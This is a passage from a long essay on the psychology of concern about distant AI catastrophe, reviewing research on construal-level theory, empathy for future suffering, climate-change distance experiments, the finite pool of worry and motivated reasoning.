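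The surveys also present two dates together, so respondents can hardly avoid comparing them and have little else to compare. People rarely think about AI this way. Someone who expects an AI disaster in 2060 doesn't usually compare it with an identical one in 2030, and may just ask herself whether the prospect is frightening. Menon and Zhang gave each participant only one date, and worry about job loss hardly varied with it. Their participants could have felt equally worried about 2026 and 2060 and still have chosen, if forced, to prevent the earlier losses first.

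## The view that distant events feel abstract

Someone who thinks about a disaster in 2076 without comparing it with an earlier one may worry little because she can hardly picture it. This explanation usually draws on construal-level theory, the idea that people think about distant events more abstractly. But the theory doesn't clearly predict that distant dangers are less worrying, and a large international study found very little of the effect the theory depends on.

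### What the theory predicts about worry

A construal is the way a person represents something in their mind. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman (2003) distinguish "high-level" construals, which contain the few general features that make an event what it is, from "low-level" ones, which include concrete and incidental details. For example, a scientist can think of running a study as advancing science (high-level) or as entering the data she collected this morning (low-level).

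Trope and Liberman suggest that thinking about distant events abstractly begins as a sensible habit. People usually know few details about distant events and can put off practical decisions about them, so they get used to thinking of such events in general terms. The theory's distinctive claim is that the habit persists even when people know just as much about a distant event as about a near one. Ben knows less about the AI systems of 2076 than Ann knows about those of 2031, so his thinking would be somewhat vague even if the theory were false.

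The theory can explain Ben's calm only if a later date makes an AI disaster more abstract and the abstractness makes it less worrying. Only the first step is part of the theory. Trope and Liberman hold that distance makes details matter less and general features matter more, so its effect on judgement depends on whether the details or the general features seem worse. "Peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers" sounds milder than "cheating", so they predict that the same act will seem worse when it is further in the future.

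An AI catastrophe, like cheating, may seem worse when people think about it abstractly. In general terms it is the end of humanity, but the details that come to mind might be a frozen bank account or a power cut. Abstract thinking also draws attention to values and aims more than to how something would happen. Ben could therefore be more troubled than Ann by the loss of everything humanity might have achieved, while she thinks about whether her street would have electricity.

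The theory also predicts that people can be more overconfident about distant events than about near ones, because they leave out details that would normally give them doubts. Ben might therefore be too sure that researchers will have solved the problem by 2076, though a pessimist could just as easily be too sure that they will have failed.

### Locking a door tomorrow or next year

In 1998, Liberman and Trope published an experiment in which 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. The choices for locking a door, for example, were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Researchers call this questionnaire the Behavior Identification Form, and a person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

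The people who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations (written d = 0.92). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person imagining next year would have the more abstract score about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That is a large effect, but 32 people are too few to measure it well. If the two groups were the same size, the difference had to exceed roughly 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A true effect of 0.1 or 0.2 could have passed that threshold only if chance had greatly exaggerated it. Journals tend to publish significant results, so a set of small published studies can make a weak effect look strong.

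Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment on a far larger scale in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025; final version published 2026). Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected data from 11,775 people, mostly students, and randomly assigned each to one of four experiments. Two of the experiments closely followed earlier studies of distance in time and space. The other two adapted the same method to social distance and likelihood, for which the team found no suitable study to copy.

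| Kind of distance | Near version | Distant version | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A home just outside one's own city | A home near a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person much like oneself | A person very unlike oneself | none | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend who is 95% likely to move house | A friend who is 5% likely to move house | none | 0.03 |

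In the time experiment, the 2,941 participants chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. This gap is about a third of a description, while an effect as large as the original would have produced a gap of almost four. A person picked at random from the next-year group would have the more abstract score only about 52% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.003 to 0.16. The results also varied by activity, with five of the 19 shifting significantly in the predicted direction and five shifting significantly the other way.

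The reversed result for social distance was a side effect of the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions mostly sound nicer than its concrete ones, and participants chose the nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect of social distance disappeared and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

The questionnaire can detect changes in abstract thinking. When researchers directly told people to think about events more abstractly or more concretely, scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations. But the questionnaire covers only part of what the theory means by abstractness, mainly the difference between why someone does something and how they do it.

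A separate project reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory (2025)* reports attempts to replicate 20 randomly selected studies, each with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Nineteen of the 20 attempts failed.

### The defence of the theory

Defenders of the theory answered Calderon and colleagues in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants in some samples were inattentive, that some people took part in a language that wasn't their own, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. They also argue that the instructions about distance were confusing or weak, or mixed distance with pleasantness, and that the questions meant to check those instructions didn't test the ones participants had received.

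The commentary reports a reanalysis of some of the replication data and another study, both of which showed an effect of time on abstractness. It also gives a reason to expect this effect, since general features change less over distance than details do. For example, someone who locks a door in 2040 will still be securing a house but may not be using a key.

Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their article already contains evidence on several of these objections. In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants couldn't correctly say which date they had been asked to imagine. Excluding them made the confidence interval just include zero, but the estimate stayed at 0.08, so such inattention can't be hiding a large effect.

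Poor translation is also unlikely to have hidden an effect. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by country or language, though their test could have missed modest differences because the average sample in the time experiment had only about 37 people. But if the original effect had appeared at full strength only in American laboratories, which supplied 22% of all participants, the overall average would still have been about 0.2, above the top of the confidence interval.

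The objection about the checks is fair, because only participants in the other three experiments rated how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt. Next year was rated almost a full standard deviation more distant than tomorrow, so people clearly regard it as further away when asked. But that doesn't show that the people choosing descriptions felt the distance while choosing.

It is harder to decide whether the instructions were too weak. They closely followed the 1998 wording, which produced a large effect, and that would be surprising if the wording were too weak. But the original participants first described seven activities in their own words, which may have made them think harder about the date. Calderon and colleagues dropped this task, partly on reviewers' advice.

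An earlier experiment suggests that stronger instructions do help. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students at one Californian university select the exact date a day or a year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining their lives at that time. They excluded anyone who entered the wrong date or later misremembered it. Among the remaining 485 students, those who imagined the later date chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, and the others chose 12.6, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished experiment with 897 people in which distance made descriptions more concrete, by 0.18 standard deviations.

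Other changes to the method can also produce an effect. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* reports one when the same people considered events at different distances. This design makes small effects much easier to detect, but it also encourages participants to compare dates, as the surveys about saving lives did.

Levit, Grinfeld and colleagues, in *Level of Detail in Near and Far Future Imagined Events*, measured something closer to the ordinary idea that the distant future is vague. In six studies with 1,749 people, they asked how much detail participants' imagined events contained. Participants imagined a probable meeting in more detail than an improbable one, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the effects of spatial and social distance were smaller. For distance in time, however, they relied on comparing age groups. Older adults imagined their retirement in more detail than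 younger adults did, but older adults have had more reason to read pension statements and talk to retired friends.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the replication's design and measurements. It recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. This advice is reasonable, but the theory can explain attitudes to AI only if the effect is large enough to account for them.

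The defenders are probably right that time has some effect on abstractness, since the replication's main analysis also found one. The effect may be larger when people spend a minute imagining the date. If each standard deviation of abstractness lowered worry by half a standard deviation, which is a generous assumption, the effect found by Sánchez and colleagues would lower worry by 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect in the replication by only 0.04. A difference of decades might have a larger effect than a difference of a year, but these experiments don't show that. Given these figures, Menon and Zhang's finding that AI forecast dates had almost no effect on worry is unsurprising.

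### Distress about future suffering

People might also feel less about future suffering without thinking about it more abstractly. Trope and Liberman describe an older hypothesis that feelings lose influence with delay faster than less emotional judgements do. Someone choosing a meal for next month would then give more weight to nutrition and less to taste than someone choosing tonight's dinner.

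In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno tested whether people care less about another person's pain when it is in the future. They ran four experiments with 4,698 people in total. In the first, 399 people read about a woman, Mary, tripping while jogging and breaking her ankle in either 2022 (the year of the experiment) or 2047. In the second, 672 people read about Mary wheezing and struggling for breath in 2023 or 2048. Participants rated how distressed they felt about her situation and how much pain she was in.

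People who read about the future Mary were less distressed, by 0.23 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but they did not predict significantly less pain. Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect the pain to be the same but are less bothered by it. If so, philosophers who argue that pain is equally bad whenever it occurs may persuade people without changing how they feel, since most people already accept that the injury will hurt as much.

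Participants did predict slightly less pain for the future Mary, by 0.15 and 0.14 standard deviations in the two experiments, about half the drop in distress. Neither difference was significant by itself, but chance is an unlikely explanation when the two experiments are pooled. Some participants may have assumed that medicine would be better in 2047. However, a further experiment in which participants predicted only pain found no significant difference. Even if people do expect a little less pain in the future, this probably explains only part of the drop in distress.

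In the third experiment, Coleman and DeSteno told 2,448 people they could give some or all of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, and keep the rest. The decisions of five participants, drawn at random, would be carried out with real money. Half the descriptions said that donations help people who suffer from respiratory illness today, and the other half said they help people who will suffer from it in 200 years. Average empathy was 0.34 standard deviations lower for the future sufferers, but the average donation fell only from $10.50 to $9.89.

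In Coleman and DeSteno's statistical model, lower empathy accounts for this entire gap. But participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match what they gave. Others may have given less because they doubted that money donated today could help anyone's lungs in 200 years.

A fall of 6% is far smaller than the discounting in the surveys by Cropper and colleagues. This may be partly because giving to a charity isn't the same as choosing whose life to save. But each donor also saw only one date, and people seem to discount a later date much less when they have no earlier one to compare it with.

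Imagining a future sufferer also made people value future generations more. After reading about Mary in the second experiment, participants rated their agreement that people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now matter as much as people alive today. Those who had read about the future Mary averaged 4.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.81 for those who had read about the present Mary. They were also more in favour of treating 300 people in 50 years instead of three people now, although participants overall still leaned towards treating the three. A follow-up with a control group indicated that the future story had raised the value people placed on future generations, not that the present story had lowered it.

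The people who felt less distress were the ones who said that future lives matter more. Measuring only distress or only moral opinions would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether the later date made people care less. Thinking about one particular future person may remind people that future generations will consist of individuals, even if her pain moves them less than a living person's would.

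In the fourth experiment, Coleman and DeSteno tried to reverse the fall in empathy. Some of the 1,179 participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary's facial expression and the sounds she made as she struggled for breath 200 years from now. Their empathy rose to about the level of people who had read about her in the present. However, no one did the same exercise for a present-day Mary, which might have raised empathy for her too and left the gap as wide as before. The experiment therefore shows that picturing future suffering vividly can make people care more about it, but it doesn't show that the usual gap in empathy is caused by a lack of vividness.

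These results are hard to apply to Ann and Ben because Coleman and DeSteno compared the present with the future. Mary is already hurt in the 2022 story, but she may never trip in the 2047 one. By contrast, AI disasters in 2031 and 2076 are both in the future and both uncertain. Empathy also did not fall much more at 200 years than at 25, although the stories and questions differed. If most of the fall comes from moving an event from the present to the future, Ann and Ben should feel similarly about their disasters.

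Coleman and DeSteno suggest that people may find it especially hard to imagine how technology that doesn't yet exist will affect future generations, because they have experienced nothing like it. This difficulty would weaken Ben's feelings about advanced AI, but it would also weaken Ann's unless the systems of 2031 closely resemble those she already uses.

### Stories that make a risk feel close

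In experiments released in October 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people much more help with imagining a danger. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The researchers' system, the As-If Machine, then writes a plausible opening for a story about each participant, predicts how the event would affect them, and suggests short continuations whenever they pause while writing. Participants accepted about one in six of its suggestions. The system mostly supplied the setting and physical details, while participants supplied the worry and panic.

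In the earlier comparison with ready-made stories, the exercise made cuts to science funding and an attack on satellites feel closer by almost the same amount. The effect was larger when compared with people who had used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, at 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Compared with that group, support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could easily have been chance.

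Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had more settled opinions about science funding than about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading one, but it made almost no difference among those who knew more.

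This explanation fits the results, but Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't vary how settled people's opinions were. Some participants reported another problem, that the story drew their attention to their own difficulties and away from the policy. A person who spends six minutes imagining a 14-month wait for a doctor may end up wanting a doctor sooner without thinking about how the government trains specialists.

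People also learned things from the satellite stories. About a third of the participants' comments on what had worked mentioned discovering how much they relied on satellites, or how vulnerable this made them. For example, some participants had not realised that card payments depend on satellites. What they learned may partly explain why they changed their minds, and the feeling of closeness may have had less effect than it seems.

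Vivid details can also make a danger less believable. Some participants rejected the 14-month wait as unrealistic, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". People would probably raise the same objection to a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. The 2026 forecast in Menon and Zhang's experiment may similarly have seemed too soon to take seriously. Describing exactly how advanced AI could kill everyone helps people picture it, but also gives them more details to doubt.

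Making a danger feel close may therefore change opinions about AI policy most among people who have not yet thought much about it. It may still not lead them to act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough by itself to change behaviour. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions and intentions immediately after the writing, so it is unknown whether the increase in support for protecting satellites lasted.

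## What climate research found about distance and concern

Psychologists have studied how distance affects concern for much longer with climate change than with AI. The belief that people ignore climate change because it feels remote has shaped many campaigns. For example, the Australian Psychological Society recommends highlighting local effects, such as a town's growing number of extremely hot days, according to the psychologist Ben Newell in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). An early survey seemed to support this approach, but later experiments have mostly been disappointing.

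### Surveys of distance and concern

Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analysed interviews held in early 2010 with 1,822 people in Britain. People were more concerned if they expected climate change to affect their own area and people like themselves, if they expected its effects sooner, and if they were more certain it was real. Together, the measures of distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern.

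Part of the link between distance and concern arises because some of the survey questions about the two were nearly the same. One measure of distance was whether climate change would have a big impact on "people like me", and one measure of concern was how concerned respondents were about its effects on them personally. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect larger effects are more likely to expect those effects to reach them.

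A correlation also can't show that distance reduces concern, and Spence and colleagues warn that they cannot identify causes from their data. Someone who worries about the climate may read more about it and so learn of damage close to home. Someone who thinks scientists exaggerate will probably expect little damage nearby and feel little concern, without either causing the other. Spence and colleagues counted such scepticism as part of psychological distance, and the last answer on their time scale was "never". Someone who chooses "never" expects no damage, so distance in time doesn't explain their lack of concern.

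The researchers also asked people how prepared they were to use less energy. People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more prepared to do so, although this belief was not significantly linked to concern. Some people may save energy because they think climate change is unfair to the poor, even if they don't feel threatened themselves.

Most people don't seem to think of climate change as distant. In the 2010 survey, 41% said Britain was already feeling its effects, and very few said the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed 27 opinion polls and found the same pattern around the world. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, cites a poll in which 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans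 and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll, however, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly.

These polls mostly measure when people think climate change starts, which may be long before the damage they fear most. Someone can blame climate change for last summer's heat and still expect the worst disasters in 2080. The polls do show that few people think climate change is entirely a future problem, but not that its worst effects feel close.

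Van Valkengoed and colleagues also found that people who see climate change as more distant don't necessarily do less about it. In the 30 experiments they reviewed, making it seem closer didn't reliably lead to more action. Some attempts have succeeded. *The Future is Now* reports that 333 Australians read a text that made climate change seem near or distant, and that it affected their concern and intentions by changing how distant climate change felt.

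### The 63-country tournament

For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises meant to change their views about the climate, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies on scales from 0 to 100.

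One exercise aimed to reduce psychological distance. Participants read about two recent natural disasters in their own region and identified the parts of their lives that climate change affects. They then imagined it happening today and wrote about what it would do to their family and community. This raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points, more than any other exercise. Average belief was already 85.7, so it had little room to rise, and the exercises affected belief most among people who had been unsure.

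Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6 points, among people who wrote a letter to the future. They imagined a child now under five as a 30-year-old with a family in about 2055, and wrote to that family about what they themselves had done and wanted to do to protect the planet. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites this result to defend campaigns that make climate change feel less distant.

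These results support such campaigns less than they appear to. The first exercise also included the statement that humans are undoubtedly the main cause of climate change, which could raise belief without making anything feel closer. The letter required participants to think about a date more than 30 years away. It may have made future people feel closer, but participants also had to describe their own good deeds and how they wanted later generations to remember them. After doing that, they may have found it awkward to oppose a carbon tax.

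Neither exercise led people to do more. At the end, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. People who had done either exercise appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. These exercises were among the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes writing may have wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the other exercises increased tree planting, but these two did not.

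Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that vivid accounts of the damage make planting a tree seem pointless. A campaign that makes a danger feel close without giving people anything useful to do could have the same effect.

### Changing only the date

The tournament changed too many things at once to show how much the date matters. In *Here and now, there and then* (2016), Laura Rickard, Janet Yang and Jonathon Schuldt came closer to isolating the date's effect. Participants read about life in New York City or Singapore after the city's "departure date", when the local climate becomes unlike anything in recorded history. The researchers randomly set this date at 2020, 2047 or 2066. At publication, the earliest date was about four years away and the latest was 50, a gap much like the one between Ann's forecast and Ben's.

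The effect of the date depended on people's politics and where they lived. According to UMaine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, American conservatives supported climate policy most when the text described New York in 2066, the nearer city but the latest date. Rickard suggests that a date as close as 2020 may cause despair and helplessness. Readers may also have doubted that New York would change so much so soon.

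However, the result for conservatives could easily be due to chance. Only 193 of the 376 participants were from New York State, according to the review *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*. With six versions of the text, about 32 New Yorkers would have read each version, and only some of those were conservatives. The experiment is better evidence against a large, general preference for acting on early dates than it is for late dates working better.

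A more recent experiment with 700 Republicans separated the date from other kinds of distance. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025), a working paper, reports that the researchers independently varied a natural disaster's date, location, likelihood, severity and victims. Support for climate action rose when the disaster was more severe or its victims were more like the respondent, but the date generally made no significant difference. Neither did the disaster's likelihood, even though it is reasonable to care more about a likelier disaster, so the respondents may have paid little attention to dates and probabilities when they could think about the victims instead.

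Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, tried a larger change with 222 people in Germany, mostly young and left-leaning. Some read that the destructive effects of climate change would arrive in the next few years, and others read that they would come later than scientists had expected. The texts also gave different accounts of how fast glaciers were melting and whether extreme fires had reached Europe. Even so, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought catastrophic harm was.

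Uysal and colleagues treat this as a failed attempt to change how people saw the risk. But participants could have accepted the later date and still thought the harm just as likely. The researchers didn't ask participants when they expected the harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether people ignored the date or believed it and found it irrelevant.

Researchers can also change how close a date feels without changing the date. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes a 2010 experiment in which people marked the year 2020 on a line that began in the present. For some the line ended in 2025, which put 2020 most of the way along it, and for others it ended in 2085, which put 2020 near the start. People with the longer line felt closer to 2020, and those who felt closer tended to have stronger intentions to protect the environment and to report doing more to protect it. This is one of the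 cleaner results in favour of the usual assumption that people worry more about what feels near, although it relied on self-reported behaviour.

The average effects may be weak because distance has opposite effects on different people. In two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, people who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while people who focused on near effects relied more on their fear. If this explanation is right, an early date should increase support among people who are already frightened and do little for people who aren't. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) similarly reports that frightening messages about the near future made people see climate change as more of a problem than hopeful ones did.

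### A limited pool of worry

People might neglect distant dangers because nearer ones use up their capacity to worry, an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. If so, Ben could find AI as frightening as Ann does but have no capacity left to worry about it after thinking about his mortgage and his mother's health. The hypothesis predicts that when people become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others.

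The Covid-19 pandemic was a good test because it suddenly gave almost everyone something urgent to worry about. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Worry about the two tended to rise together, and the idea that they are connected didn't fully explain why. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a limited pool of attention, but they found little evidence of a limited pool of worry.

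British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid. But people in the UK tweeted less about climate change, according to The Psychologist. Web searches changed even more. They reached their highest level in years after Greta Thunberg addressed the United Nations in September 2019, but searches about environmental issues had dropped to new lows by the following summer, according to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

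Worry can grow during another crisis. According to UNSW, the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, despite the pandemic. Newell attributes the rise largely to the bushfires of 2019 and 2020.

A survey may miss some of the ways nearer problems crowd out concern about the climate, because the interviewer brings the subject up. Someone who hasn't thought about the climate for a month can still truthfully report being very concerned, but people seldom act on a danger they aren't thinking about. Near problems also tend to have deadlines, so people can keep putting a distant one aside without thinking it any less serious.

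This could explain why many Americans say they are concerned about losing control of AI but rarely put it first when they have to choose. If so, a later forecast date would lower the priority people give to AI more than it lowers their stated worry. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI. But Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe don't reduce concern about AI's immediate harms, which is further evidence against a fixed pool of worry.

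### What carries over to AI

AI campaigners should check whether people think advanced AI is distant before trying to make it feel closer. Many Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey already expected superhuman AI soon, so telling them it is close would mostly repeat what they believe. Newell suggests that climate campaigners instead persuade people that they can act and that their actions will work. That advice probably applies to AI too, but it is harder to follow because an ordinary person has no obvious equivalent of driving less or eating less meat.

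The gap between opinion and effort is also likely to apply to AI. A few minutes of writing can make people slightly more supportive of a policy, but there is no reason to expect them to put more effort into preventing an AI disaster than into planting trees.

The small effects on belief may not carry over to AI, because opinions about AI are less settled. Participants in the tournament's scientific-consensus exercise read that 99% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening and that human activity is the main cause. AI researchers are much more divided about the risk of catastrophe, so messages about it could change more minds, in either direction. Frightening messages could also do harm. In the tournament, "doom and gloom" messages made people more willing to share climate information but appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change.

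AI campaigners also have fewer real events to point to. The tournament's distance exercise used real disasters from each participant's region, such as Hurricane Harvey in Texas. AI campaigners can describe fraud, cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers, but the catastrophe they warn about exists only in forecasts, which people can dismiss. The letter to 2055 would also be awkward, because a person worried about extinction can't assume that anyone will be alive to read it.

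Dates also matter differently for action on climate change and on AI. Carbon dioxide released today will still be warming the planet in 2066, so cutting emissions now directly reduces the damage then. The early-work share therefore stays fairly high even for distant climate damage, but it can be very low for technical research on distant AI. Someone who treats climate damage in 2020 and 2066 as equally good reasons to cut emissions could sensibly treat AI disasters in those years differently. So the weak effect of dates in climate experiments doesn't show that dates should have little effect on what people do about AI.

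People also get repeated chances to become concerned about climate change. If Newell is right about the bushfires, many Australians took the danger more seriously after seeing part of it. An AI catastrophe might follow years of smaller accidents that have the same effect, but it might also come with little visible damage beforehand, so people who wait for the danger to feel close could become concerned too late.

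## The view that people believe what is comfortable

Ben may expect advanced AI in 2076 because he doesn't want to worry about it now, whereas in most explanations the distant date is the cause of his calm. If his wish to avoid worry does shape his forecast, campaigners who made 2076 feel closer would achieve little, because he would soon find reasons to expect advanced AI in 2090 instead.

The belief that advanced AI is far off is unusually convenient. Someone who holds it can accept every argument about the danger, put the chance of disaster at one in ten, and still keep their job and savings. Nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They can delay acting without denying the danger, just as people can put off writing a will without denying that they will die.

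### How people reach the conclusions they want

Few people can decide to believe something, so a wish would have to affect a forecast indirectly. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that wishes influence which memories and rules of thumb people use. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more easily than her bad ones. She may also come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She then feels she has judged the evidence fairly, because she doesn't notice how much she left out. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

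Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification they think would persuade a neutral observer. They often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the evidence is strong.

If she is right, wishes should affect forecast dates more than they affect many other beliefs about AI. Someone who wants to think that AI can't write working software has to ignore what it does every day. But people can quickly find a respectable justification for very different arrival dates. Someone who would like advanced AI to arrive after 2060 can cite the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose figures easily allow for such a date, and someone who would like it by 2030 can cite Lifland and colleagues.

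People may still expect advanced AI to be far off for reasons unrelated to their wishes. In the 1970s, critics argued that people in every experiment on motivated reasoning might have reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Ben may distrust every bold forecast about AI because he has heard for ten years that driverless cars were about to replace drivers. He would then give the same late date even if he longed for advanced AI to arrive. To show that a wish affected his belief, a researcher would have to change the wish without changing the evidence.

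### Avoiding fear

This view usually holds that people want to avoid being frightened. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the public's weak response to warnings about extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. On this account, a warning that AI will kill everyone catches people's attention, but they then dismiss it to protect themselves. The researchers suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such messages and act on them.

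Some of the researchers' own evidence fits this account badly. They report that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI chatbots. Those stories were also about death, and the deaths of children. The researchers also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say influenced public opinion and policy. They argue that audiences could relate to it because many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, and it implies that people can pay attention to a terrifying danger if they can picture it, so fear alone can't explain why they ignore one.

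Experiments on reminders of death also count against simple avoidance. People tend to allocate fewer resources to others in the future than to others in the present, but *It's Only a Matter of Time* reports that this tendency reversed when people had first been thinking about death. The researchers' explanation is that thinking about death makes people want to have a lasting effect on others. The same desire may be why writing a letter to a family in 2055 increased support for climate policy in the 63-country tournament.

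These results should be treated with some caution, partly because a later project across many laboratories failed to reproduce one of the best-known effects of death reminders, that they make people defend their worldview more strongly. That failure weakens the fear explanation at least as much as it weakens the evidence against it, since the explanation depends on that effect. Thinking about one's own death also differs from thinking about extinction. A grandmother reminded that she will die may want to leave something to her grandchildren, but that would make little sense if she expects AI to kill them too.

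### Avoiding a costly remedy

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the solution, which the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call "solution aversion". Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century, and then about a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats.

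Conservatives are not the only people who do this. In another experiment, on violent home break-ins, the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun control. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the number of break-ins when the remedy was looser laws.

The difference between 22% and 55% is large, but the samples ranged from 120 to 188 people, so each percentage probably describes a few dozen Republicans at most. The remedy may also have changed how much readers trusted the text. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may suspect that a campaigner chose the figure, even without any wish to avoid the tax. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) concludes only that dislike of the remedies "may be partly" responsible for Republican scepticism about environmental science.

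Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) ran a much larger test of motivated reasoning about the climate, *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*. They surveyed 4,000 American adults, expecting to find that motives shape beliefs about climate change and make people seek out slanted information, but found no evidence of either. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results, so the researchers couldn't drop a disappointing outcome. An article from the labour economics institute IZA suggests that some people may partly define themselves by not believing in climate change and so not care what researchers say about it. Their denial would then be a way of belonging to a group and might have little to do with petrol prices.

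Solution aversion could easily apply to AI, because how soon people would have to accept a remedy depends on when advanced AI arrives. A programmer who relies on AI at work and would hate a pause in its development can agree that a pause might be necessary one day, but if advanced AI is fifty years away, no pause is needed yet. The same mechanism could make people who already want to regulate technology companies too ready to believe that the danger is close.

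Solution aversion is a less promising explanation of what the general public thinks. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll would accept safety standards that slowed AI development, so they have little reason to deny the problem to avoid that remedy. It would more naturally explain the calm of investors and developers, or of someone like Ben who suspects that taking the danger seriously would mean changing careers.

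### Protecting income or standing

Some people would lose money or status if others thought AI was dangerous. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) provide a little evidence on whether this affects what those people say. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include researchers, executives and other public figures. The odds that a conclusion about AI's risks and effects was pessimistic rather than neutral were about a third lower for technology executives than for academics.

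That difference was only marginally significant, and executives were no more likely than academics to be optimistic. The difference also can't show that executives' interests shaped their opinions, because people who think AI is dangerous may avoid running technology companies.

Researchers also have reputations to protect. A professor who has told students for thirty years that human-level AI is a fantasy would find an early date embarrassing. One who needs a grant has a reason to avoid a late date, because a funder may not be interested in a technology that is a century away. Armstrong and Sotala describe predicting AI in 15 to 25 years as a compromise that would suit many researchers. That is soon enough to make their work seem relevant, but late enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers.

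### Whether forecasters predict what suits them

The best-known claim about wishful AI forecasts is the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 and named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people tend to place favourable predictions about future technology at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetimes, so they expect AI just in time to save them from death.

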